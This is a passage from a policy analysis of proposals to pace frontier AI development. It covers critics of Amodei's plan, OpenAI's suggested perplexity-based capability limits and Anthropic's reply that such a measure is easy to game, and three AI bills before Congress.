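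Other critics think the plan asks for too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an agreement with China. Lifland wants an immediate pause to buy time and show that the United States is serious. On this view, a q calculated only from American labs leaves out the rivals that matter most. Amodei supports talks with China and welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents, but a hotline wouldn't let either government check whether the other had slowed down.

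Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei revealed a training delay at Anthropic alongside the second essay. This is better evidence than a signature, because delays cost money. But Anthropic chose the delay, so it is little evidence of whether the company would keep to a limit set by someone else.

### Agreeing on what to measure

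On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is a score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower scores mean better predictions.

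A shared measure would help labs that will follow a rule only if their rivals do. If each lab published its perplexity on the same text, the others could see who was close to the limit and would not have to rely on phrases like "adequate testing", which a rival can interpret as it likes.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push labs toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. A lab could stop just short of the limit and use such training to make its model much better at a skill such as hacking. It would still comply with the rule, while a competitor that had actually slowed down would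 fall behind.

Kaplan's objection is serious. A measure that labs can game may be worse than none, because each lab will suspect the others of gaming it and q will fall. But every lab has a motive to prefer the measure that makes its own models look least dangerous. So it matters who chooses the measure, and so far two large competitors have been debating it in blog posts. Open-weight developers and Chinese labs would also have to use the same measure for the limits to hold across the industry. The exchange has at least led both companies to publish figures that outsiders can check.

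Neither company has yet accepted a limit it opposed. They agree that limits would be useful but disagree about a technical question that more evidence could help settle. A better test will come if a body that both companies recognise chooses a measure that one of them still thinks is wrong.

### The bills before Congress

A federal law could change several terms of the inequality at once. It would add penalties and bind every American lab, including those that had signed nothing. It could also authorise cooperation that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place.

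They differ in how much they would reassure a lab about its rivals:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so labs could still make very different promises.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A lab waiting for approval would know that its American competitors had to wait too.
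- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to combining a limit on speed with a way to verify it.

The labs have had plenty of access to the people writing these bills. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). But Congress is more open than the White House meetings were, because the public can read a bill, groups that dislike it can lobby against it, and voters can remove the people who passed it. Trahan has argued that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Chinese developers have no such influence over Congress, and an American law would do little about models that people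 can download from abroad.

None of the proposals is law, so they offer no evidence about compliance. They do make it easy for a lab to say that it would slow down if everyone had to, because a company that expects every bill to fail risks little by supporting a strict one. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, Duball reports, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, has called consensus on it "elusive". A company's support would be more convincing if it followed the bill's terms before they became binding. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.
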